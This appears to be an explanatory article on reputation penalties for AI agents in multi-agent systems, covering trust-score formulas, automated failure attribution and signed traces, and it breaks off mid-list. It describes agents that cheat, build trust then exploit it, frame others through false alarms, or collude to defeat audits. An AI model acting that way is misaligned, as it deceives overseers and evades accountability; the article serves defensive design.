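# Lowering trust in AI agents that produced or passed on faulty outputs: evidence, size and limits of reputation penalties

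## What is a trust score for an AI agent, and what happens when it is lowered?

A trust score is a number that represents how much one party relies on an agent, based on the agent's record. An agent here is a program that carries out tasks and exchanges messages with other programs like it. Most of the agents discussed below run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When several agents work together, one will eventually produce a faulty output, and the others may pass it on. One response is to lower the score of the agent at fault so that the group relies on it less. The penalty is the size of this reduction.

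*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of groups of AI agents, defines such a group as at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared memory, joint decisions or delegated actions. Debating teams and hierarchies under a coordinating agent both qualify. The participants may all run on the same underlying model.

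Four agents that prepare market reports will serve as an example throughout. A researcher reads sources and writes notes, a summariser condenses the notes, a checker approves or rejects the summary, and a writer publishes the result. In one report, the researcher writes that sales of a product grew by 40 per cent, but the figure in its source is 4 per cent. The summariser repeats the error, the checker approves it and the writer publishes it. If the system counts the bad report against all four agents equally, each now has a record of 18 good results and one bad one.

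The false figure is a fault, meaning a wrong, unsupported or harmful output, whatever its origin. The producer of a fault is the agent whose output first contains it, in this case the researcher. A forwarder is an agent that passes on a fault it received from another agent. The summariser, the checker and the writer are all forwarders, though the checker is harder to classify because its approval was also a wrong output. Some failures have no clear producer. Yang and colleagues describe pieces of a prompt that are harmful only in combination, and truthful reports that steer a group towards a false belief.

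Trust is broader than the score. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2025) defines trust as one party's subjective belief about how likely another is to act as expected, even without monitoring. The paper distinguishes this from trustworthiness, the quality that makes a party deserve trust. A score is an attempt to measure trustworthiness and can be too high or too low. Reputation is a trust score that a group shares, based on the experience of several parties. The writer may keep its opinion of the researcher private, but agents that have never worked with the researcher can see its reputation.

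The evidence behind a score comes from direct experience or from witness reports, which are statements by one agent about the conduct of another. Direct experience is the most reliable measure, according to Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2022), in *Survey on social reputation mechanisms*, but an agent may have little of it. They describe a mechanism of 2010, ARRep, designed for networks in which computers exchange files without a central server, that mixes the two:

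R = α·D + (1 − α)·W

D is the score from direct experience, W the score from witness reports, and α the confidence in direct experience. With fewer than M dealings, α equals the number of dealings divided by M; from M onwards it is 1, and the witnesses no longer count. Suppose the writer has used the researcher's notes four times, with three good results and the one bad, so that D is 0.75. Other agents report 15 good results out of 15, so W is 1. With M set at 20, α is 0.2 and the score comes to 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.95. (The full formula also gives more weight to recent experience and to credible witnesses.)

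Here the witnesses' reports almost cancel out the writer's own bad experience, which is reasonable only if those reports are sound and independent. Yang and colleagues warn that when agents share models, contexts or sources, their agreement can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Fifteen favourable reports from agents that run on the researcher's own model, and may miss the same errors, deserve less weight than fifteen from unrelated agents.

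### Where the idea comes from

In *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, Marsh (1994) aimed to express trust in a form simple enough to build into an artificial agent. His scale runs from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1. He excluded +1 because he regarded it as blind trust, in which an agent no longer considers the other party at all. Zero means no trust, perhaps only because the agent doesn't know the other party, while distrust requires a judgement about what the other party has done.

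Marsh also distinguished between an agent's basic disposition to trust, formed by all its past experience, its general trust in a particular other agent, and its trust in that agent in a particular situation. He wrote that he would trust his brother to drive him to the airport but certainly not to fly the plane. Situational trust matters most for the market reports, because a researcher that misreads tables may still be excellent at finding sources, and a single score can't show both.

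Marsh describes trust values as subjective probabilities of trustworthy behaviour, but his scale includes negative numbers, which probabilities cannot be. Later mechanisms use different ranges. ARRep and the beta score both run from 0 to 1, and the beta score is an expected success rate calculated from counts of good and bad results. BarterCast, a 2008 file-sharing mechanism, kept a range from −1 to 1 and started newcomers at 0.

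Online marketplaces tested reputation on a very large scale. eBay, founded in 1995, had 49.7 million registered users at the beginning of 2003, and few of them knew one another. In one data set covering five months, 89 per cent of the pairs of buyer and seller traded only once, so people could rarely judge a trading partner from past dealings. eBay let both sides rate each other after a sale and made the ratings public. *The Digitization of Word of Mouth* (Dellarocas, 2003) reviewed the research on the results. Buyers' comments were 99.1 per cent positive and 0.6 per cent negative, which might mean that sellers behaved well or that buyers feared retaliation. Fourteen studies of how ratings affected sales often disagreed, including on whether negative ratings lowered prices.

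At about the same time, researchers on multi-agent systems took up the problem for programs in open systems, which agents with different owners could join and leave. PosoMAS's *Bibliography for Trust and Reputation in Multi-Agent Systems* lists Marsh's thesis as seminal, along with a 2000 paper by Schillo, Funk and Rovatsos on detecting deceitful agents in artificial societies and a 2002 computational model of trust and reputation by Mui, Mohtashemi and Halberstadt. Dellarocas found the proposals from those years for implicit and decentralised feedback novel and intriguing, but complained that none included a rigorous analysis of the behaviour it would induce.

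### What a lower score changes

A lower trust score has an effect only if the system uses the score to make decisions. In data sharing, Wu and Konstantinidis note, those decisions include how much weight to give a source when merging data and which participants to admit to the joint training of a model.

The mildest consequence of a lower trust score is less weight in a vote. Suppose two agents answer a question with "40" and a third answers "4". With equal votes, 40 wins. If votes are weighted by trust score, and the two agents have scores of 0.4 and 0.5 while the third has 0.95, then 4 wins by 0.95 to 0.9. The group benefits if the two agents deserved their low scores, but a false positive (a penalty on an agent that was not at fault) may overturn a correct majority.

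A system can also send the agent fewer tasks. This limits the damage it can do, but also leaves fewer new results from which its score could recover. More checking keeps the results coming, but another agent or a person has to reread the researcher's notes every time. Removing permissions restricts an agent's actions but not its exchange of text, so the writer might still draft reports but be unable to publish them. Permissions matter because, as Yang and colleagues stress, the harm an attacker can do depends on the tools, credentials and budgets that the affected agents hold, as well as on which agents the attacker can influence. The most severe step is quarantine, which cuts an agent off from the others until someone has reviewed or replaced it. Some designs arrange such steps as graded levels of restriction.

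The effect of a penalty depends on where the thresholds lie. Marsh described an upper threshold above which an agent counts as trusted and a lower one below which it counts as distrusted, and noted that a threshold can shift with circumstances. If a researcher agent needs a score of 0.8 to keep its tasks and a writer agent needs 0.9 to publish, a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 would remove the writer but not the researcher.

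Lowering an agent's trust score does not correct the published report and can only affect later ones. Yang and colleagues observe that an intervention meant to prevent harm has to come before the effect is irreversible, so their list of responses includes blocking and rollback as well as isolation and revocation.

### Estimate or sanction

A trust score may estimate how reliable an agent will be next time. It may also be a sanction meant to make the agent, or whoever runs it, behave better. Dellarocas mentions both uses in supply chains, where shared feedback helps a firm assess suppliers it has never dealt with and disciplines suppliers who might otherwise break their contracts.

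*Reputation Feedback and Trust in Online Platforms* distinguishes two problems for buyers. A buyer may not know the quality of what is on offer, as when an Airbnb host keeps quiet about a defect in the flat. Or the quality may depend on actions the buyer cannot observe, which economists call moral hazard. A score used as an estimate helps with hidden quality, while one used as a sanction helps with hidden action. When hidden action is the only problem, an estimate is of little use. Dellarocas's later paper *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* assumes that everybody knows the sellers' costs and abilities, so the mechanism's only objective is to induce high effort as often as possible.

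A simplified auction in Dellarocas's survey shows how a sanction can deter cheating. A seller can deliver a low-quality product, which costs nothing to make and is worth 1 to the buyer, or a high-quality product, which costs 1 and is worth 3. Buyers pay first. With no record of past sales, the seller always delivers low quality, so buyers bid only 1 and the seller earns 1 per sale. A seller who could credibly promise high quality would earn 2. If every outcome becomes public and one bad delivery ends the buyers' trust for good, cheating saves the seller 1 once but loses 1 on every later sale, so a seller who expects many more sales stays honest.

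This works because outcomes are certain and the punishment is drastic. It works less well if some buyers post a bad rating after an honest sale, or a good one after a dishonest sale. A single bad rating is then poor evidence of cheating, so sensible buyers hardly change their opinion, and the seller can cheat now and then with little damage to their reputation. Dellarocas reports a proof by Cripps and colleagues that a strategic player cannot keep up a reputation indefinitely in such a noisy setting. He proposed publishing only recent ratings. In a model with opportunistic sellers and two possible outcomes, he found that showing only the latest rating was as efficient as summarizing a longer run.

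Under that rule, the researcher's public record loses its 18 good results and shows only one bad report. This may be a sound sanction, since the agent risks its whole standing on every new task, but it makes the score a poor forecast because it discards 18 of 19 observations. A designer has to decide what the score is for before deciding how long a record to keep or how much one fault should lower the score.

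Evidence from eBay suggests that better ratings change what people do. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, studied a change that reduced strategic bias in buyers' ratings. Buyers became significantly more satisfied with sellers' performance, but sellers did not leave the market in greater numbers. The improvement therefore seems to have come from sellers who stayed and took more care. These sellers had an income to protect, whereas an agent built on a language model has no such incentive unless its designers give it something to lose or its operator bears the loss. The finding therefore can't be assumed to hold for such agents without a test.

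### Four sources of a fault

Whether a penalty helps also depends on why the fault happened. The researcher's "40" might be due to chance, incompetence, compromise or intent, and the log entry would be the same in each case.

Chance is the most innocent of these. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one agent can succeed and fail at the same task on different days. If an agent errs on 5 per cent of its tasks, independently, it has a 62 per cent chance of at least one error in 19. Very different agents could also produce the record of 18 good results and one bad. The probability of that record is about 38 per cent at an error rate of 5 per cent, 16 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent, and 7 per cent at a rate of 20 per cent. The sensible reaction is to note the fault and run the task again. A heavy penalty would deprive the group of a good agent, and its replacement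 would make chance errors too.

An incompetent agent fails for a lasting reason. For example, the researcher may misread every table laid out in a certain way. Dellarocas's survey describes a similar case, the "inept" seller, who always delivers poor quality because they lack the ability to do better. For such an agent, the estimate should fall, preferably only for that kind of task, much as in Marsh's situational trust. A sanction achieves nothing, because the agent cannot do better work. If the weakness lies in the model, giving the work to another agent on the same model doesn't help either.

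Compromise means that an attacker has gained control of the agent or of something it depends on. Yang and colleagues distinguish attackers who control outside content, act through a user's access, control a member of the group, or control shared infrastructure such as the coordinator. An attacker of the first kind could plant the figure 40 on a web page, and a researcher agent that was working properly would copy it. In that case, the remedy is to block the page. If the attacker controls the researcher itself, its 18 good results may date from before the takeover, and its average of 0.95 is no guide to what it will do next. It needs to be quarantined at once, because lowering its score by a few hundredths per fault would leave it working for far too long. After a thorough repair, the old record may again describe the agent accurately.

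The remaining cause is intent, where the agent or the person who instructs it wants the wrong output. Earlier good results may then be part of the plan. Dellarocas notes that online traders, too, can build up a good reputation and then "milk" it by cheating. An estimate based on past results is least reliable in this case. A sanction can discourage such behaviour, but only if it reaches whoever gains from the false figure, who may be the operator who wrote the researcher's instructions.

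## How can a fault be traced to the agent that caused it?

In the market-report example, the fault is easy to trace if the system kept its messages. Anyone who reads backwards from the published report finds "40" in the summary and in the researcher's notes but not in the source. Attribution, or deciding which agent and step caused a failure, is much harder when the log has a hundred messages, nobody knows the right answer, or an attacker controls one of the agents.

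### Evidence from strongest to weakest

The best evidence is a failed check that anyone can repeat with the same result. Examples are a program that fails a test, a column of figures that doesn't add up to its stated total, and a digital signature that doesn't match the message. Such a failure leaves little doubt that something is wrong, but it may not show which agent is responsible. If three agents edited the program, somebody has to run the test on each version to find the edit that broke it. Passing a check proves less, because the researcher's notes could carry a valid signature and still contain the wrong figure.

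A mismatch between the researcher's notes and their source is nearly as good evidence. The notes have 40 where the source has 4, and a reader can confirm this in a minute. Somebody still has to judge whether both passages are about the same product and year, and the source has to be reliable. If an attacker planted the figure 40 on the web page, the notes will match it and the comparison won't reveal the fault. Web pages also change, so the system needs to store the page as it was when the researcher read it.

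Other faults are a matter of judgement, such as a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. For these, a system can send the log to an auditor, a separate model that tries to find the agent at fault. Auditors can be used for almost any kind of fault, but they are often wrong.

A complaint from another agent in the group is weaker evidence still, because the complainant usually sees only part of the work and may itself be at fault. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) simulated a supply chain of six agents, each handling one step, from certifying the raw material to receiving the goods in a shop. The experiment planted a defect at one of the first five steps, and an agent that noticed something wrong could name the step it suspected. In 59.5 per cent of the episodes analysed with GPT-4.1 mini, no agent named the right step. With Claude Haiku 4.5 the figure was about 27 per cent.

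The complaints also depended on where an agent stood in the chain. When six companies each ran one step, GPT-4.1 mini agents were right in 6.1 per cent of cases if the defect came from their own company, compared with 37.2 per cent if it came from another. An agent at the step where the defect enters finds it in the material it receives, and so blames an agent earlier in the chain. Arslan rejected the explanation that agents were shielding their owners, because accuracy varied just as widely with position when a single company ran all six steps.

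Disagreement with the majority is the weakest evidence that an agent caused a fault, because a lone dissenter may have misread the source or may be the only agent that read it correctly.

### Why agreement between similar agents counts for little

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Two answer yes and one answers no. If their errors are independent, the chance that the pair is right and the dissenter wrong is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. The chance that the pair is wrong and the dissenter right is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, so the odds are nine to one that the dissenter is wrong.

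If the two agreeing agents run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, the two chances become 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9, which are equal. The second agreeing vote then adds no information, so the votes give no grounds for penalizing the dissenter.

Real agents fall between these extremes. Chance errors will appear in one copy of a model and not in another, but copies share their training, and often their instructions and sources, so they tend to share lasting weaknesses.

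*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) suggests how alike copies of the same model can be, although it measured cheating and not honest error. In each of its 420 teams, three agents on the same model worked alongside a fourth that stayed silent, set an honest example or set a deviant one. When the fourth member was silent, every agent on GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated, and no agent on Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 did. On the other three models, between 78 and 83 per cent of agents cheated. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents all cheated in every condition without ever reading the fourth member's message, so they can't have been copying it. If three agents in a team all cheat and the fourth is honest, a majority vote would single out the honest one as the suspect.

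Arslan's supply chain shows the same thing for complaints. When the defect was a missing document, chains on GPT-4.1 mini blamed the first step in 95 per cent of episodes, regardless of where the gap was. Five such complaints reflect the same model bias, so a trust score should count them roughly as one. Mixing models helps, though Arslan cautions that independently developed models can share biases too.

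### How often automated attribution is right

Most research on attribution uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. A mistake is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, would have turned the failed run into a success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ(i,t) be the same run with agent i's action at step t corrected. Then:

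Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0; otherwise Δ(i,t) = 0

If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest one counts as the cause. In the market-report example, the report would have been sound if the researcher had given the correct figure or the checker had rejected the wrong one. Under this rule, the researcher is at fault because it acted first. That is sensible for somebody repairing the system, but it means the checker gets no blame.

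Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems in a data set called Who&When. Three experts spent about 84 hours deciding which agent and which step to blame for each failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their verdicts and settled those by discussion, so the labels treated as correct in this field are partly judgement calls. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also describes such labels as costly and often ambiguous. According to *DeFA* (2026), some failures in a newer data set, Who&When Pro, have more than one acceptable answer.

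The 2025 experiments tested GPT-4o on the logs. When it read a whole log at once, it identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases on average, but the right step in under 9 per cent. When it read step by step and stopped at the first mistake it detected, it identified the right agent in only about 32 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent. The 53.5 and 14.2 per cent figures are often quoted together, although they come from different procedures. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on the step fell almost to zero.

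Methods from September and October 2026 do considerably better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) starts at the step where the failure became visible. A language model identifies the earlier messages that fed into that step and marks where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where it was corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat an action without making progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps. For each one, the model estimates whether fixing it would have made the run succeed, without running the system again.

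*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also maps which steps depend on which, then examines the steps around the main suspect more closely. Its formulas use the correct answer as an input, but a working system seldom has that answer. The table gives percentage accuracy on the Who&When data, separately for the 58 logs from a hand-built system and the 126 from automatically generated teams. The methods above the last row did not receive the correct answer.

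| Method | Agent, hand-built | Agent, generated | Step, hand-built | Step, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 29.1 | 4.2 | 19.1 |
| Whole log at once (Zhang and colleagues) | 53.4 | 51.1 | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| Step by step (Zhang and colleagues) | 32.8 | 26.0 | 8.8 | 15.3 |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1 | 66.7 | 32.8 | 50.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, average over six models | – | – | 20.7 | 44.8 |

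Liao and colleagues' method identifies the right agent in about 69 per cent of cases and the right step in about 45 per cent, when results are weighted by the number of logs. That is real progress in a year and a half, but the method still blames the wrong agent in nearly one case in three. With newer models in place of GPT-4o, it identified the right agent in only 54 to 56 per cent of the generated logs, which suggests that the procedure may suit some models better than others.

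Test conditions matter when comparing such figures. Giving the model the right answer usually helped in the 2025 experiments. *CoLFA* (2026) provides the answer on Who&When, though its prompts also tell the model to judge each action by what the agent could have known at that step, which is a fair principle for penalties. *BLADE* (2026) withholds the answer and removes any information that would reveal where the experimenters had planted errors, which is closer to the conditions in a live system.

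A method can also identify the right agent for the wrong reason. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may speak many times in one log, so a method can pick the wrong message and still identify the right agent. The agent's trust score would then fall by the right amount, but the record would cite a message with no fault in it. If the system keeps separate scores for different kinds of task, it could lower the wrong one.

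One failure that Wang and colleagues analyse shows how hard it can be to single out one agent as the cause. A team of agents had to find the missing character in a program written in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. The web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions, the coordinating agent passed them on without checking, and a third agent then made up a solution, answering "k" when the correct answer was a backtick. The method attributed the failure to the third agent because correcting either earlier step would have reduced the damage without fully repairing it. A designer who thinks the trouble began with the incomplete search would blame the web-browsing agent instead.

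Wang and colleagues offer their method as a diagnostic aid for people, and explicitly not as an automated mechanism for judgement or accountability. Automatically lowering an agent's trust score based on the method's output would be using it as such a mechanism.

### Auditors that repeat an accusation

When different companies run the agents, an auditor may see only the reports each agent filed, not the full log, and those reports can contain accusations. Arslan tested how auditors respond to such reports, using auditor models different from those of the agents under review.

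The auditor often repeated what it read. When no GPT-4.1 mini agent had named the true origin, the auditor found it in 4.1 per cent of episodes, far below the 20 per cent expected from guessing at random among the five possible steps. When given the raw documents from those same episodes, the auditor was right in 60.3 per cent.

To find out why the auditor's accuracy was so low in episodes where an agent had named the wrong step, Arslan deleted only the clause in the reports that read "Suspected origin" followed by a step number. Accuracy in those episodes rose from 4.1 to 45.2 per cent. The deletion lowered accuracy from 70.5 to 55.7 per cent when an agent had named the right step, because the auditor lost a useful hint.

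Removing the accusation therefore helps only if the agents are wrong often enough. Removal adds 41.2 points when they are wrong and subtracts 14.7 when they are right, so the two effects balance if the agents are wrong in about 26 per cent of episodes. The GPT-4.1 mini agents were wrong far more often, so removal clearly helped. The Claude Haiku 4.5 agents were close to their own break-even point, and removal left the auditor's overall accuracy almost unchanged.

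The auditor relied just as heavily on agents' complaints when there was no defect. It accused nobody in the 7,996 episodes in which every agent stayed silent. When an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent agent in 34.4 per cent of episodes with GPT-4.1 mini agents and 62.6 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. A designer who treats the complaint and the audit as independent findings would therefore count one mistake twice. A hostile agent could also use a false alarm to frame another agent.

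This was a simulation, and the deletion test was exploratory. The results did not support the study's pre-registered hypothesis that shared responsibility would make agents slower to raise the alarm as chains grew longer. But the harm from wrong accusations reappeared with stronger auditors and in a second simulated setting, a software supply chain. On GPT-4.1 mini chains, GPT-5 as auditor rose from 5.0 to 28.1 per cent after the deletion, and Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 13.5 to 52.5 per cent. In the software setting, the deletion did no clear harm. A cautious design would keep the agents' observations and accusations in separate fields, and have the auditor reach a verdict before it sees the accusations.

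### Signed execution traces

Attribution also fails when agents can alter the record. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) designed a signed trace for groups in which each agent does part of a task and chooses which agent gets the rest. The trace uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce, and hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a text that change if the text changes.

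1. The user signs an opening message with the task, an identification number, a deadline and a list of permitted agents.
2. The first agent does its share and writes a message containing its result, the remaining work, the time, the step number, and the names of sender and receiver. It copies in the user's identification number, deadline and list, and adds a hash of the previous message.
3. It signs the hash of its own message, appends message and signature to the trace, and sends the whole trace to the next agent.
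4. The receiver checks the signatures and hashes, the names, the deadline and the step number, and whether the user's conditions are unchanged. It also checks that it has not already accepted the same step. If a check fails, it rejects the message.
5. The last agent sends the result and the trace to the user, who can pass them to an auditor.

In symbols, with H for the hash, the message at step i is:

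m(i) = (ID, time, i, deadline, sender, receiver, result, remaining work, permitted agents, H(m(i−1)))

If the summariser in the market-report example changed the researcher's notes, the researcher's signature would no longer match them. A signed figure can still be wrong, as the 40 was, but once somebody has found the error, the trace proves which agent wrote it.

Some violations can be traced to exactly one agent. An agent that signs a message with an altered deadline is responsible for that violation. An agent that signs two different messages for the same step of the same task is also responsible, since an honest agent signs each step only once.

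When one agent rejects another's message, an auditor who didn't see the exchange can't tell which of them is at fault. Suppose the writer reports that a message from the checker had an invalid signature. The checker may have sent a bad message, or the writer may have received a good one and lied. Only a trusted party that watched every message could tell the two cases apart, so Laws and colleagues blame the link between the two agents and list both as suspects.

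When a receiver rejects a message, at least one of the sender and the receiver is malicious, provided the network never damages messages. If both were honest, the sender would have signed the message correctly and it would have arrived unchanged, so the signature check would have succeeded and the receiver would have accepted it. On an unreliable network, two honest agents could end up on the list.

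Laws and colleagues expect repeated cases to show which of the two suspects is at fault, because a malicious agent will keep turning up in blamed links while an honest one will have clean dealings with its other partners. This is plausible where agents change partners often. In the fixed chain of the market reports, repeated cases may never separate the two, because the writer deals only with the checker. A lying writer would leave the same records as a checker that sends bad messages only to the writer.

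Many attacks break none of the protocol's rules, so the auditor also includes a language model that reads a summary of the trace and names a suspect. Laws and colleagues tested the whole system on teams of four agents, with 13 kinds of attack. Its list of suspects included the culprit in 98 per cent of cases on average. For four of the attacks, the list always contained two agents, one of them innocent. A measure that penalises such extra suspects averaged 83 per cent across all attacks. The hardest attack to trace was the one most like the market-report error, in which an agent passes a false intermediate result to the next. The system named the right agent in 83 per cent of those cases.

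These figures are much higher than those on Who&When, partly because the task was easier. The instructions told the model that exactly one agent was an adversary and asked it to pick one even if none looked malicious. The attribution tests used only traces from attacks, so they don't measure the rate of false positives on honest runs. Arslan found that when the auditor's instructions asserted that a defect existed, the auditor reported one in 62.3 or 83.3 per cent of flawless episodes in which no agent had complained, depending on the agents' model. With neutral instructions, it reported none.

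The design also assumes that attackers do not collude. Suppose the researcher and the checker are both malicious and the summariser between them is honest. If each attacker disputes a message on its link with the summariser, the summariser appears in two blamed pairs and each attacker in only one. The pattern of blamed pairs, which is meant to clear honest agents, would then implicate the summariser.

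### Charging agents by the probability of blame

An error rate of this size would lower the trust scores of innocent agents. Suppose 100 tasks fail, and for each failure a system takes 0.1 off the score of the agent the auditor names. At 53.5 per cent accuracy, about 46 of the 100 penalties fall on the wrong agent. Innocent agents lose 4.65 points in total, compared with 5.35 for the agents at fault. At the 69 per cent accuracy of the best 2026 method, about 31 penalties would still be misplaced.

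One correction is to multiply each penalty by the probability that the named agent is to blame. If that probability is 53.5 per cent every time, the correction achieves little, because every penalty shrinks to 0.0535 and innocent agents still bear 46.5 per cent of the total. It helps more when the auditor can tell strong cases from weak ones. For example, the auditor might be right 82 per cent of the time in 50 of the failures and only 25 per cent of the time in the other 50, which is no better than guessing among four agents. Its overall accuracy would still be 53.5 per cent.

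| Rule | Lost by agents at fault | Lost by innocent agents | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 0.1 | 5.35 | 4.65 | 46.5% |
| Penalty × 0.535 every time | 2.86 | 2.49 | 46.5% |
| Penalty × 0.82 or × 0.25, by case | 3.67 | 1.68 | 31% |

For a blamed link with no other evidence, the same rule would charge each of the two agents half the penalty.

It also matters which agents receive the misplaced penalties. If the penalties fall on agents at random, a really bad agent still stands out over many failures. Zhang and colleagues found something like this in their hand-built system. All three of their methods were often wrong on single cases, but the agent each method blamed most often was the one human experts had blamed most often.

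More data does not help if the auditor keeps wrongly blaming the same agent. Suppose the four market-report agents each cause 25 of the 100 failures, but the auditor tends to blame the first agent in the chain, as the GPT-4.1 mini agents did. It names that agent, the researcher, in all 25 failures the researcher caused and in 46.5 of the 75 it did not. The auditor's accuracy is again 53.5 per cent, but the researcher receives 71.5 penalties and the other agents receive 9.5 each.

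Here the probability has to depend on which agent the auditor names. An accusation against the researcher is right in only 25 cases out of 71.5, or 35 per cent. Multiplying the researcher's 71.5 penalties by 0.35 reduces them to the equivalent of 25, the number it should receive. The other three agents are still penalised too little, because no weighting can recover faults that the auditor blamed on a different agent.

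The designer has to estimate these probabilities from failures whose causes are already known, and can't rely on the auditor's own statements of confidence without testing them. Arslan similarly recommends measuring how reliable agents' accusations are before deciding whether to show them to the auditor. Such measurements hold only while conditions stay roughly the same, so the designer has to repeat them when the agents or the auditor switch to a new model.

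## What rules turn a detected fault into a lower score?

The simplest rule takes a fixed amount, such as 0.1, off an agent's score for every fault. Ten faults then bring a score of 1 down to zero, whether the agent has done ten tasks or ten thousand. Most published rules instead base the drop on the agent's record or current score, and the size of the drop for the same fault varies widely between them. The researcher agent from the market reports can serve as an example. It has 18 good results followed by one bad one, the false 40 per cent, and it now commits one new fault.

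### The beta reputation system

A score can come from simple counting, as Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed. If an agent has r good results and s bad ones:

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The formula follows from assuming that an agent succeeds at a fixed but unknown rate and that every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any results come in. A curve called the beta distribution, updated after each result, describes how plausible each rate is. The score is the average of this distribution, which is also the probability that the next result will be good. The added 1 and 2 have the same effect as starting every agent with one imaginary good result and one imaginary bad one.

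The researcher's score is 19/21, or 0.905. The new fault lowers it to 19/22, or 0.864. An agent with no record starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/3 after the same fault, a drop of 0.167 compared with 0.041 for the researcher.

The newcomer loses four times as much because its score rests on so little evidence. This is easier to see if the formula is written as an update, with x equal to 1 for a good result and 0 for a bad one, and r and s counted before that result:

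new score = old score + (x − old score) / (r + s + 3)

The score moves part of the way towards the latest result. A newcomer's first result moves it a third of the way, while the researcher's twentieth moves it only 1/22 of the way. TRAVOS, a later system built on the beta score, also calculates how much confidence the score deserves. *Explaining Reputation Assessments* (Nunes, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) describes this confidence as the share of the beta curve that lies within a chosen distance of the score. Before the new fault, with a distance of 0.1, confidence is 0.20 for the newcomer and 0.92 for the researcher.

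Newcomers also recover faster. One good result brings the newcomer back to 0.5, but the researcher needs ten in a row to get back above 0.905. If these swings seem too large, a designer can change the imaginary results. For example, if agents of this kind usually get 95 per cent of tasks right, each could start with 19 imaginary good results and one bad one. A first fault would then lower its score from 0.95 to 0.905.

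In Jøsang and Ismail's system, a partly satisfactory result can add 0.5 to both r and s, and results from more valuable transactions can carry more weight. Because these amounts can vary, it is easy to scale an agent's penalty to the probability that it is to blame. If that probability is 53.5 per cent, the system can add 0.535 to s instead of 1, and the researcher's score falls to 0.882.

Jøsang and Ismail also require that evidence be independent and that none be counted twice. If a complaint and an audit that only repeated it each counted as a bad result, one alleged fault would lower the researcher's score to 19/23, or 0.826.

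The order of results doesn't affect the beta score. An agent with 18 good results followed by two bad ones scores the same as one with two bad results followed by 18 good ones, although an attacker may just have taken over the first and the second may have been repaired. A long record also makes the score slow to react. After 1,000 good results, one fault lowers it only from 0.999 to 0.998. Jøsang and Ismail offered an optional forgetting factor for agents whose behaviour changes.

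### The exponential moving average

A moving average gives the latest result the same influence however long the record is:

new score = (1 − a) × old score + a × x

Here a is a constant between 0 and 1. With a at 0.1 and a starting score of 0.5, the researcher reaches 0.925 after its 18 good results. The first fault lowers the score to 0.832, and the new fault lowers it to 0.749. This second drop of 0.083 is twice the drop in the beta score. The order of results now matters too. If the old fault had come at the beginning, the researcher's score would have been 0.917 before the new fault and 0.826 after it.

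Each fault removes the same fraction of the current score, here 10%, so the agents with the highest scores lose the most. An agent with 10,000 good results falls from almost 1 to 0.9, while a newcomer at 0.5 loses only 0.05. The newcomer loses less than the researcher, but would lose more under the beta score.

A moving average is useful if an attacker takes over an agent with a long clean record, because twelve faults in a row bring any agent's average below 0.3. The beta score of an agent with 1,000 good results would fall that far only after 2,335 faults.

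The drawback of the moving average is that it never settles. If an agent errs at random on 5 per cent of its tasks, its beta score approaches 0.95, while its moving average keeps varying around 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Two chance faults in a row lower the moving average from 0.95 to 0.77, and such a pair occurs about once in 400 tasks. A smaller value of a makes the score steadier, but also slower to show that an agent has really become worse.

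FIRE, another reputation system that Nunes and colleagues describe, uses a close relative of this rule. It takes a weighted average of past ratings, in which a rating of age t has the weight

weight = e^(−t/λ)

and λ is a constant that sets how fast old ratings fade. If results arrive at regular intervals and the history is long, this is the same as a moving average. With λ equal to ten intervals, a is about 0.095.

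When an agent works irregularly, measuring a result's age in time, as FIRE does, gives different scores from measuring it in tasks. Suppose the researcher produced its 19 results on 19 consecutive days, λ is ten days, and the system records each result as 1 or 0 (FIRE itself uses ratings from −1 to 1). A fault on the next day lowers the score from 0.89 to 0.79. If the researcher is idle for a month first, the same fault lowers it from 0.89 to 0.27. The score doesn't change during the break because all the old weights shrink in proportion, but by the end they are so small that one new result outweighs them all. An agent that works only now and then would therefore lose much of its score over a chance error, which measuring age in tasks avoids.

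### Multiplicative weights

The beta score and the moving average judge each agent separately, whereas *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) starts from the group's decision. The method requires every member to answer the same yes-or-no question and somebody to supply the correct answer later. It would suit four agents that all check the same figure, but not the chain of researcher, summariser, checker and writer, because each of those does a different job.

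1. Every agent starts with a weight of 1.
2. The group adds up the weights behind "yes" and behind "no", and gives the answer with the larger total.
3. Once the correct answer is known, the system multiplies the weight of every agent that was wrong by a constant β between 0 and 1. Agents that were right keep their weight.

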